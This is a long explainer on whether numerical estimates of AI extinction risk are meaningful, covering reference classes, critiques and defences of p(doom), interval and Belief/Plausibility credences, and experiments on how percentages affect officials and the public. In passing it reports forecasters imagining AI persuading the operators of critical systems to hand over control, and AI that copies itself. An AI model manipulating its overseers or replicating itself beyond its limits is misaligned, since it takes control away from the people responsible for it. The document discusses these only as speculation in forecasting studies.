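An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a set of past cases that forecasters call a reference class. The estimate depends on who counts as similar, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that different choices might change it by 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to several wider groups, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

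The choice of reference class can also decide the answer before anyone looks at AI. According to *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, any estimate should start from zero because the base rate for human extinction is zero. But humanity's survival so far does not justify a probability of zero. Humanity has lasted roughly 3,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction had been 0.1% in each, it would have had about a 5% chance of surviving them all, so the record suggests that the risk from older dangers was below 0.1% a century. None of those centuries contained advanced AI. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started instead from species that met a more intelligent one, many of which died out. The choice between the two classes depends on how much AI resembles a new species, which is much of what the two sides disagree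 about.

With a good model, people can estimate the probability of an event without relying on past cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system needs by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and the result has no bearing on whether people could control such a system. Even a good model cannot give the probability that it is itself wrong, so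 an estimate based on the model alone is incomplete.

People can build models out of guesses, but their judgement still determines the answer. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives a probability to each of eleven claims, such as "AI won't be a physical threat", and calculates a 37.5% chance of doom. Its author thought this far too high and lowered it. The final figure, though given to two decimal places, therefore depends on what the author considered a reasonable answer.

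Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster who gives a subjective probability still needs past cases or a model to base it on, and only avoids having to explain it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave almost zero. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation. Some imagined AI persuading the people who run critical systems to hand over control, or cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. A forecaster with a proven record might deserve trust without an explanation, but nobody can score forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the people who make these forecasts lean towards worry, because people enter AI research believing that AI will change the world and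 enter forecasting out of concern about existential risk.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

They object to governments relying on forecasts of AI extinction, but they do not claim that giving a one-off event a probability is wrong in principle. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise, think companies may find them helpful, and grant that better evidence could in theory make them reliable. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models because a forecaster gave extinction a 10% probability would be unable to justify that figure to the people the ban harmed, as it would have to.

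This argument is about when a government may coerce people, so someone could accept it and still publish her credence. It also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but a reader commented that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either. Judging whether a policy raises or lowers a risk is easier than judging the size of the risk, but it still requires a judgement about the same unprecedented event. Their other recommendation, to favour policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible, avoids this problem.

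Another reader questioned what the number means. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, but nobody can make a similar estimate for AI. Companies make their systems controllable for ordinary commercial reasons, so any realistic future with powerful AI includes some effort to control it. This is a good reason to distrust estimates that assume "no work on safety", such as Adam Gleave's 60–70%. A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating the risk on the course she expects the world to take.

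Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations." They distinguished uncertainty that more research can resolve from uncertainty that it mostly can't. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% estimate of nuclear war within a decade, by contrast, mostly reflects the unpredictability of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if research might show that it is zero, and they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative.

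The asteroid example is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because 2% was a sensible number to publish while the question was open. Astronomers could defend it because they understood orbits. The problem for AI forecasters is therefore that they lack a comparable model, not that the risk is speculative. The nuclear example is also awkward, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat a 10% probability of one as meaningful. They had accepted in their first essay that the lack of a reference class for AI was "a matter of degree, not kind".

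### Three coins and a team of forecasters

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) defends giving probabilities to one-off events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with it. Alexander imagines a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has divided into "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50% in each case, although we know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. Ordinary language works the same way. "No" is the right answer to whether vaccines cause autism, which scientists have studied thoroughly, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the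 answer can ask.

Alexander adds that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people find that absurd, and he thinks this shows how much they know, including that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. The 50% is doubtful because it depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. Dividing it into extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither would, by the same reasoning, give extinction a probability of one in three. But Alexander's main point depends only on the claim that nobody is completely ignorant.

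Alexander also describes Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden would be impeached. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would reach a similar figure, and it would change by a sensible amount as news came in. An oil company that used the team's numbers would do better than one that picked numbers at random. If critics insist that such a figure is not really a probability, he is willing to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

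Estimates of extinction risk from AI lack most of these properties. Nobody can check their calibration, and good forecasters give very different figures. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% and its experts at 3%. Forecasters also disagree about how much new evidence should change their estimates. In the institute's later project, a finding that AI could copy itself would have changed the sceptics' estimates proportionally far more than the concerned group's.

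Defenders can point out that forecasters have done well on events that seemed unique. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone following the figures could see the danger growing, while in late January President Biden was calling an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase that Sherman Kent had wanted analysts to avoid. But the invasion had a precedent, since Russia had also invaded Ukraine in 2014, and there is no precedent for AI wiping out a species.

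### What choices between bets reveal

Another defence of credences doesn't depend on a track record of past cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed measuring a person's credences by the bets she would accept. On de Finetti's version, her credence in an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Anyone who has to choose between such bets has to weigh the event somehow, whether or not she approves of putting a number on it.

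Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but a choice between dangers can also measure a person's probability of extinction. Suppose a woman can remove either the risk that AI causes extinction within the next ten years or a lottery in which somebody draws one ball from 100 and everyone dies if it is red. She removes the AI risk if the lottery has one red ball, but the lottery if it has 50. Her choice must change somewhere between 1 and 50 red balls, and followers of Ramsey and de Finetti would say that the number where it changes, as a percentage, is her credence that AI will cause extinction in that time.

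The argument is weak where it assumes that her choice changes at a single number. She may be sure of her choice up to 3 red balls and again from 20, and have no settled preference in between. Defenders might say that she is indifferent in that range, but this can be tested. Suppose she can't choose when there are 8 red balls. If the two dangers seem exactly equal to her, adding a ninth ball should make her abolish the lottery, which is now the greater danger. If she still can't choose, she was not indifferent at 8, and the interval from 3% to 20% describes her belief better than any single figure.

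An interval credence doesn't expose a person to a certain loss, as inconsistent bets do, but it can lead her to miss a certain gain. Suppose her credence that an AI accident will kill a million people by 2030 is between 3% and 20%. If a ticket pays $1 in that event, she will buy one for at most 3 cents and sell one for at least 20 cents, so no bookmaker can trap her into a certain loss. But if one person offers to sell her a ticket for 9 cents and another then offers to buy one from her for 11 cents, she will decline both offers, although accepting both would have earned her 2 cents whatever happened. Anyone with a single credence would have accepted at least one, because a credence of 9% or more justifies buying and one of 11% or less justifies selling. The interval describes her belief more accurately, but to act well she may have to choose a figure within it.

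The limits of an interval are also imprecise. A person who can't tell 8 red balls from 9 probably can't say whether her upper limit is 20 or 21. Imprecision in a limit, as in a single figure, does little harm unless a decision depends on the exact value.

In 1937 John Maynard Keynes wrote "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and how soon a new invention would become obsolete. Taken literally, this would be a credence of anywhere from 0 to 100%, the widest possible interval, and someone who held it could never learn from evidence. Evidence that triples the odds moves an interval of 3–20% up to about 8–43%, but no evidence can move either end of an interval of 0–100%, just as none can move Jensen Huang's zero. Keynes added that the need to make decisions forces people to behave as if they had worked out the probabilities.

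### Belief, Plausibility and probability

Some researchers want to keep the numbers but replace the single probability with several figures. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that most uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, and that probability is better suited to randomness. He illustrates the difference with an example in which someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

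- Belief is the strength of the evidence that a star will come up. Only one face certainly has a star, so Belief is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two faces are certainly blank, so Plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%.
- Probability, if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, is 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

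If she had seen all six faces, the three figures would be the same. The gap between Belief and Plausibility therefore measures her ignorance.

Belief in an event and Belief in its opposite need not add up to 100%. Lohn gives the example of a witness, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies an 80% Belief that he is guilty but not a 20% Belief that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

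For AI, Lohn suggests describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. He calculates probability as *C* / (*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out. The final column of the table instead counts half of the ignorance for catastrophe and half against it.

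| *C*, *N*, *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, Lohn's rule | Probability, ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The first two rows show two ways to arrive at 25%, the concerned group's median at the start of the Forecasting Research Institute's project. The first expert thinks she knows everything relevant and that the evidence is three to one against catastrophe. The second has almost no evidence, but the little she has is also three to one against. Lohn thinks a policymaker should treat these as different claims. The third row is for an expert who says "25%" but means that she has that much evidence for catastrophe and none against it.

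Lohn's rule for turning the three numbers into a probability is less convincing than the rest of his proposal. Under that rule, someone who had seen only one face of the die, and found a star on it, would have to conclude that a roll was certain to show a star. Someone who had seen no faces would have to divide zero by zero. Splitting the ignorance evenly avoids both results but raises the second expert's estimate from 25% to nearly 50%. Her original estimate therefore depended on an assumption about the 99.6% of the matter that she knows nothing about.

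Lohn also shows that two groups could have equally strong evidence for catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250. If both groups put the evidence for catastrophe, *C*, at 0.0005, and the sceptics put the evidence against it, *N*, at 0.4995 while the concerned group put it at 0.0015, their probabilities would be 0.1% and 25%. They would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and the extent of their ignorance. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, whose arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

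Lohn's proposal does not support using words instead of numbers. When a single die is rolled for a star, the answers to "how certain is it?", "how likely is it?" and "how plausible is it?" are 17%, 33% and 67%, and someone who says there is "a real chance" of a star could be answering any of the three questions. "Plausible" is especially unclear. On Lohn's definition, an AI catastrophe is 99.7% plausible to an expert whose Belief in it is 0.1%, and a listener who heard only the word would not know that the Belief was so low. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

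The extra numbers are hard to combine. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Lohn's results depend on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Dempster's rule ignores the cases in which the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts those cases as ignorance.

| What the rest of each expert's certainty means | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
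|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The same two expert figures can thus give a combined Belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had much less practice with them. Still, an analyst choosing a row in this table must ask the experts what they meant, which someone averaging 15% and 20% could easily forget to do.

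### One number and how far it might move

Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, objects to replacing an uncertain 0.37 with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely", because both throw information away. He would state the 0.37 and add its resilience, for example by saying that an hour's more thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two.

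The same can be done for Lohn's die. A person who gives a star a probability of 1/3 can convey her ignorance without any new terms by adding that seeing one more face would move her to 1/2 if it has a star and to 1/4 if it is blank. She thinks a star on the next face is half as likely as a blank, so the weighted average of these two probabilities is 1/3, as it must be.

Lewis also worries about rounding in the middle of a calculation. The probabilities of Joseph Carlsmith's six steps multiply to 5.1%, but rounding each to the nearest ten percentage points, with halves going up, gives 6.3%, more than a fifth higher. An error of that size hardly matters for a figure that could be wrong by a factor of three, so Lewis's argument is stronger for long chains of calculation than for a p(doom) that someone gives in an interview.

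Other people can check an estimate's resilience within months, unlike every other number in this debate. If Geoffrey Hinton said "10%, and I'd be surprised to be above 20% or below 5% in a year", listeners could ask him again a year later and learn whether he understood how firm his own opinion was, though not whether 10% was right.

### Probability and confidence

Lewis's resilience is one of three things that intelligence officials may mean when they say that they have "high confidence" in an estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate them:

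- Reliability of available evidence is how far the estimate depends on facts about the case, as opposed to what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how widely sensible people could differ.
- Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate is likely to change with further study, given the time and money available.

An analyst can be nearly certain of a judgement and still report low confidence in it because the supporting evidence is thin. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was "of course" part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, so he could offer the judgement only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack.

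In standard decision theory, a 10% chance based on thin evidence should lead to the same choice as a 10% chance based on good evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the quality of the evidence still matters when a decision harms people, which is why a jury should not convict someone on a stereotype, even if the jurors feel sure he is guilty. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to governments acting on AI forecasts. Citing Friedman and Zeckhauser's paper, they say that the evidence behind the forecasts is weak and that reasonable opinions vary widely, though they don't mention responsiveness to new information.

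Officials seem to understand these distinctions without training. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College three hypothetical decisions, including one about a raid to free hostages who had a 60% or 75% chance of being in a compound. The descriptions varied in how much reliable evidence analysts had, how far they disagreed and whether they expected their estimate to change. Each factor affected at least two of the four judgements officials made about the proposals. The officials' ratings of their willingness to wait, on a seven-point scale, showed how they combined the three factors.

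| | Estimate could change with more study | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When more study might help, officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. When it would not help, they were more willing to act, especially if the analysts agreed. The scenarios were short and written, so the experiment shows that officials can use the information, but not how much weight they would give it in a crisis. In a second survey, 1,000 members of the public forecast political events and rated their own estimates in the same three ways. Their three ratings matched only 17% of the time.

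The search for Osama bin Laden shows why responsiveness, or how much new information could change an estimate, can decide whether to act or wait. Before the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Barack Obama had asked for more information the previous autumn. By spring, officials had run out of useful ways to collect it, and each week of delay gave the people in the compound another chance to leave. Obama ordered the raid because there was nothing more to gain by waiting, although the evidence was still circumstantial and his advisers still disagreed. At al-Kibar the evidence was better, but the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so officials could go on studying it.

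People who give the same probability of AI catastrophe can differ in this way too. Yael, the concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, put the risk at 22.9% and did not expect even an answer about self-copying AI to change her estimate by more than eight points. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could show that the danger rests on false assumptions. Someone who also put the risk at 22.9% but agreed with them about research would expect her estimate to move much further, perhaps close to zero. She would therefore have a reason to wait for the results, which Yael does not.

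## Do numbers mislead the people who hear them?

Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% may know that her figure is a rough judgement and that she might say 5% next year. Her listeners may assume that it is based on counted cases or a model, like the percentages they usually see in weather forecasts, medical leaflets and insurance quotes. Intelligence officials kept percentages out of their reports partly for this reason.

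Whether numbers mislead listeners is a separate question from whether p(doom) figures have a sound basis. Researchers can test whether numbers mislead by giving people the same estimate in words or in numbers and comparing their reactions.

### From hunch to number to hunch

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that numbers add nothing even as a signal of alarm. They say experts turn vague intuitions and fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague intuitions and fears.

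Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection. By their account, she bewildered experts by describing her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They wrote that 15% was about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own limit near 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700.

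Some people think that few of us have enough training to handle very small probabilities, and that most of us sort them into categories such as "insignificantly small". A policymaker might therefore hear 1% and 0.01% as equally low, although the first is a hundred times the second.

The Khan example does show that people can react to the same figure with opposite attitudes. Her 15% would have sounded hopeful to listeners used to estimates of 80% or 95%, and it sounded dreadful to people who expected something near zero. But the number also exposed the disagreement. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic about AI, Narayanan and Kapoor would have had no reason to suspect that she saw a 15% chance of disaster. A single official's remark also can't show how policymakers usually respond to such figures.

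### Officials and a hostage rescue

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers mislead the kind of people who act on probability estimates. They recruited 407 students from two advanced military education programmes, at the National War College and Air University. About 62% were American officers at or just below the rank of colonel or the naval equivalent, 13% were foreign officers, and the rest were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. Another 3,017 people took part online.

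The researchers derived three predictions from the worry that percentages make shaky judgements look solid. People who see percentages should be more willing to approve a risky action, or at least react more strongly to both good and bad odds. They should also see less need to wait for more information.

To test this, 208 War College students and 1,458 of the online participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. The researchers randomly assigned people to see all the probabilities either in words or as percentages, and varied how good the odds were. In the middle version of the rescue, it was "likely" (or 65% likely) that the Islamic State group was holding three American aid workers at a compound in Syria. If they were there, special forces were "very likely" (80%) to bring them out alive. The raid was "unlikely" (35%) to wound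 or kill civilians. The 199 Air University students read only this version. Participants rated their support for acting, and for waiting, on seven-point scales.

| Group | Scenario | Change in support for acting when people saw percentages |
|---|---|---|
| War College | All three | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| War College | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.92 |
| Air University | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.81 |
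| Online | All three | −0.45 |
| Online | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.98 |

Percentages did not consistently increase support for acting in any of the scenarios. They lowered support most in the middle versions, where the odds were neither good nor bad, so they did not amplify reactions. People who saw percentages were also more willing to wait. At Air University, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Participants felt slightly more confident in their decisions when they saw percentages, but that difference could be due to chance.

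All three predictions failed, but a flaw in the comparison weakens the result. The participants who read words saw the seven phrases in order without percentages, so they may have imagined better odds than the researchers intended. Friedman and colleagues cite a review of what such phrases typically mean to people, which gives 69% for "likely", 85% for "very likely" and 16% for "unlikely". On those meanings, the rescue has a 59% chance of success (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16% chance of harming civilians. The percentages imply 52% (0.65 × 0.8) and 35%. Some of the extra caution among participants who read percentages may be a sensible response to worse odds, and it could have hidden a small illusion of rigour.

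Friedman and colleagues leave open whether percentages made people think harder about the risk or discouraged them from acting on numerical judgements. They also point out that caution is not always right, because acting on incomplete information is sometimes the best decision.

### When officials wrote the percentages

The worry had more support when participants made the estimates themselves. The War College students and 1,561 other online participants answered 35 questions about foreign affairs. Thirty were factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. Some people answered in percentages and others chose from the seven phrases. To score the two groups fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into seven bands matching the phrases and gave every answer in a band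 the same average value.

People who used percentages were less accurate than people who used phrases. Their Brier scores were 14% worse among the officials and 11% worse among the online participants, although the gap shrank to 6% and 4% when the researchers assumed the phrases had their usual meanings. Overconfidence explained the difference. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for their phrases.

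The least accurate people caused most of the gap. Without the least accurate quarter, the gap fell to 5% among officials and 3% among online participants, and Friedman and colleagues found no reliable difference in the more accurate half of each group. One possible explanation for the gap is that people saved "remote" and "almost certain" for more extreme cases than the scale intended, which would have made their verbal estimates look more accurate than they were. The researchers expect that training could correct the problem. They conclude that, on balance, the results support using percentages, but that precision is not "a free lunch".

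When an interviewer presses for a p(doom), an expert who has never practised forecasting is therefore more likely than a trained forecaster to give too extreme a figure. Someone who thinks disaster is likely may say 95% when she should say 80%. The experiment shows less about sceptics, because its lowest band covered 0 to 14% and so treated 0.1% and 10% as the same answer.

### Trust in the figure and in the person who gives it

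Speakers who want to avoid false precision can say how uncertain their figure is, but many fear this will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it reduces trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure from an official report, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

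| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain but did not reliably reduce their trust in it or in the writers. The sentence reduced trust in both. Across the first four experiments, the sentence lowered trust in the number nearly four times as much as the range did. Neither ever increased trust, so people did not trust the writers more for admitting uncertainty.

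In the other experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed how uncertain the number seemed, presumably because readers could not tell whether the range was wide. Adding only the word "estimated" made no difference. When the figure concerned migration, people who disliked immigration trusted it less but reacted to the statement of uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website rated a story about unemployment, and van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a range did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

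Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, extended the work to the COVID-19 pandemic, with 10,519 people in the first study. Saying only that a figure was uncertain again lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did. It lowered trust in the source in one study but not in the other. Kerr and colleagues advise communicators not to replace ranges with general statements such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

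AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the 2020 study says that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". This is a fair summary for measurable facts such as unemployment. But a p(doom) is a forecast, and van der Bles and colleagues caution that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future.

Using these results to defend p(doom) raises a further problem. Unemployment figures deserve trust, so it is good that giving a range preserves it. If a figure is largely guesswork, listeners should trust it less, but "6%, with a range of 3% to 12%" may look to them like a survey result with its margin of error. They need to know where the figure came from as well as that it could be different.

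### When the "unlikely" event happens

A speaker also has to consider how people will judge her once the outcome is known. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to imagine a volcanologist forecasting whether lava would travel 3.5 kilometres. The forecast was "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the volcanologist seemed, then rated her again after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres.

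When an unlikely event happened, the forecaster lost credibility however she had worded her forecast, even though an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. She lost the most after saying "unlikely" and the least after saying "20% likelihood". Putting the word before the number did significantly worse than giving the number alone. People also judged the numerical forecast the least incorrect.

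Two further experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used forecasts of floods and forest fires. After the event happened, people judged forecasts of 20% and of 10–30% more favourably than "unlikely", and neither a wide nor a narrow range did reliably better than the single figure. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" directed people's attention to the event not happening, so they were more surprised when it did. They predict that "a chance" would do nearly as well as a number.

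In all three experiments, the format had no robust effect on how credible the expert seemed before the outcome was known, so using a number did not seem to create an illusion of rigour. But she was a geologist or volcanologist speaking about her own field, and people may already have assumed that she had data. The format also made little difference to what people did, such as ordering an evacuation or paying for insurance.

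### How far this carries over to AI

Most of these experiments used probabilities of 20% or more, and none used one as low as the estimates that divide people on AI. Probabilities that low may confuse people more, since the median chance of extinction from AI in the public survey fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the answer format changed.

Both versions of the hostage scenario told readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, so Friedman and colleagues showed only that percentages did not make people reckless when a caveat came with them. A headline that says "10% chance AI kills everyone" usually has no caveat, and the experiment did not test estimates without one.

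The results on credibility apply better to smaller AI incidents than to extinction. A company that calls a risk "low" will probably lose more trust if the harm occurs than one that said 5%. But if everybody survives to 2036, many people will conclude that Evan Hubinger's warning was wrong. Jenkins and colleagues tested only forecasts of events that later happened, so their experiments don't show whether giving a number would protect his credibility.

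### What to state with the number

Narayanan and Kapoor want each published forecast to come with a clear explanation of its process and evidence, so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough to act on. They praise the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament for publishing participants' reasons, and think governments should ignore surveys that report only pooled figures. Their advice and the experiments suggest that a stated probability should include the following.

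- The event, the date and any conditions. Without them, listeners can't tell whether two figures conflict.
- The basis, in plain words. "This is my judgement, and there is no model behind it" corrects the assumption that a percentage comes from a calculation.
- A range, or a note on how easily the figure would move. "About" and "estimated" are too weak, since readers in the trust experiments ignored "estimated" and "around". A range can also show that the speaker is torn between two very different outlooks, which a single figure would hide.
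- Whether the figure is the speaker's own view or defers to other people's. Anyone who pools several people's figures needs to know this, to avoid counting one opinion more than once.

Here is a vague sentence, invented for illustration:

> Advanced AI poses a serious risk of human extinction.

A version with all four items, also invented, might read:

> I put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at 6%, assuming governments regulate it much as they do now. A year of new research could easily change my estimate to 3% or 12%. The figure is based on my judgement of how hard advanced AI will be to control, not on a model or past cases. My own reasoning gave 10%, and I lowered it because good forecasters give much lower figures.

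The rewritten version has 72 words instead of nine. It contains four percentages, and a listener who remembers only one may remember 10%, which the speaker no longer believes. It is also duller, and an editor would probably keep only the first sentence, with the bare figure that critics object to. Campaigners who want many signatures on one sentence could not use it, because few people would agree with every part.

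A speaker who expects to be cut can put the most important qualifications in the same sentence as the number:

> My guess is that AI has a 6% chance of killing everyone by 2050, and new research could easily move me to 3% or 12%.

This takes 25 words. Listeners can tell from "my guess" that the figure is a personal judgement, and from the two other percentages how firm it is. The statement leaves out the assumption about regulation and the influence of other forecasters, which she can explain in a longer written version for anyone who wants to rely on the number.
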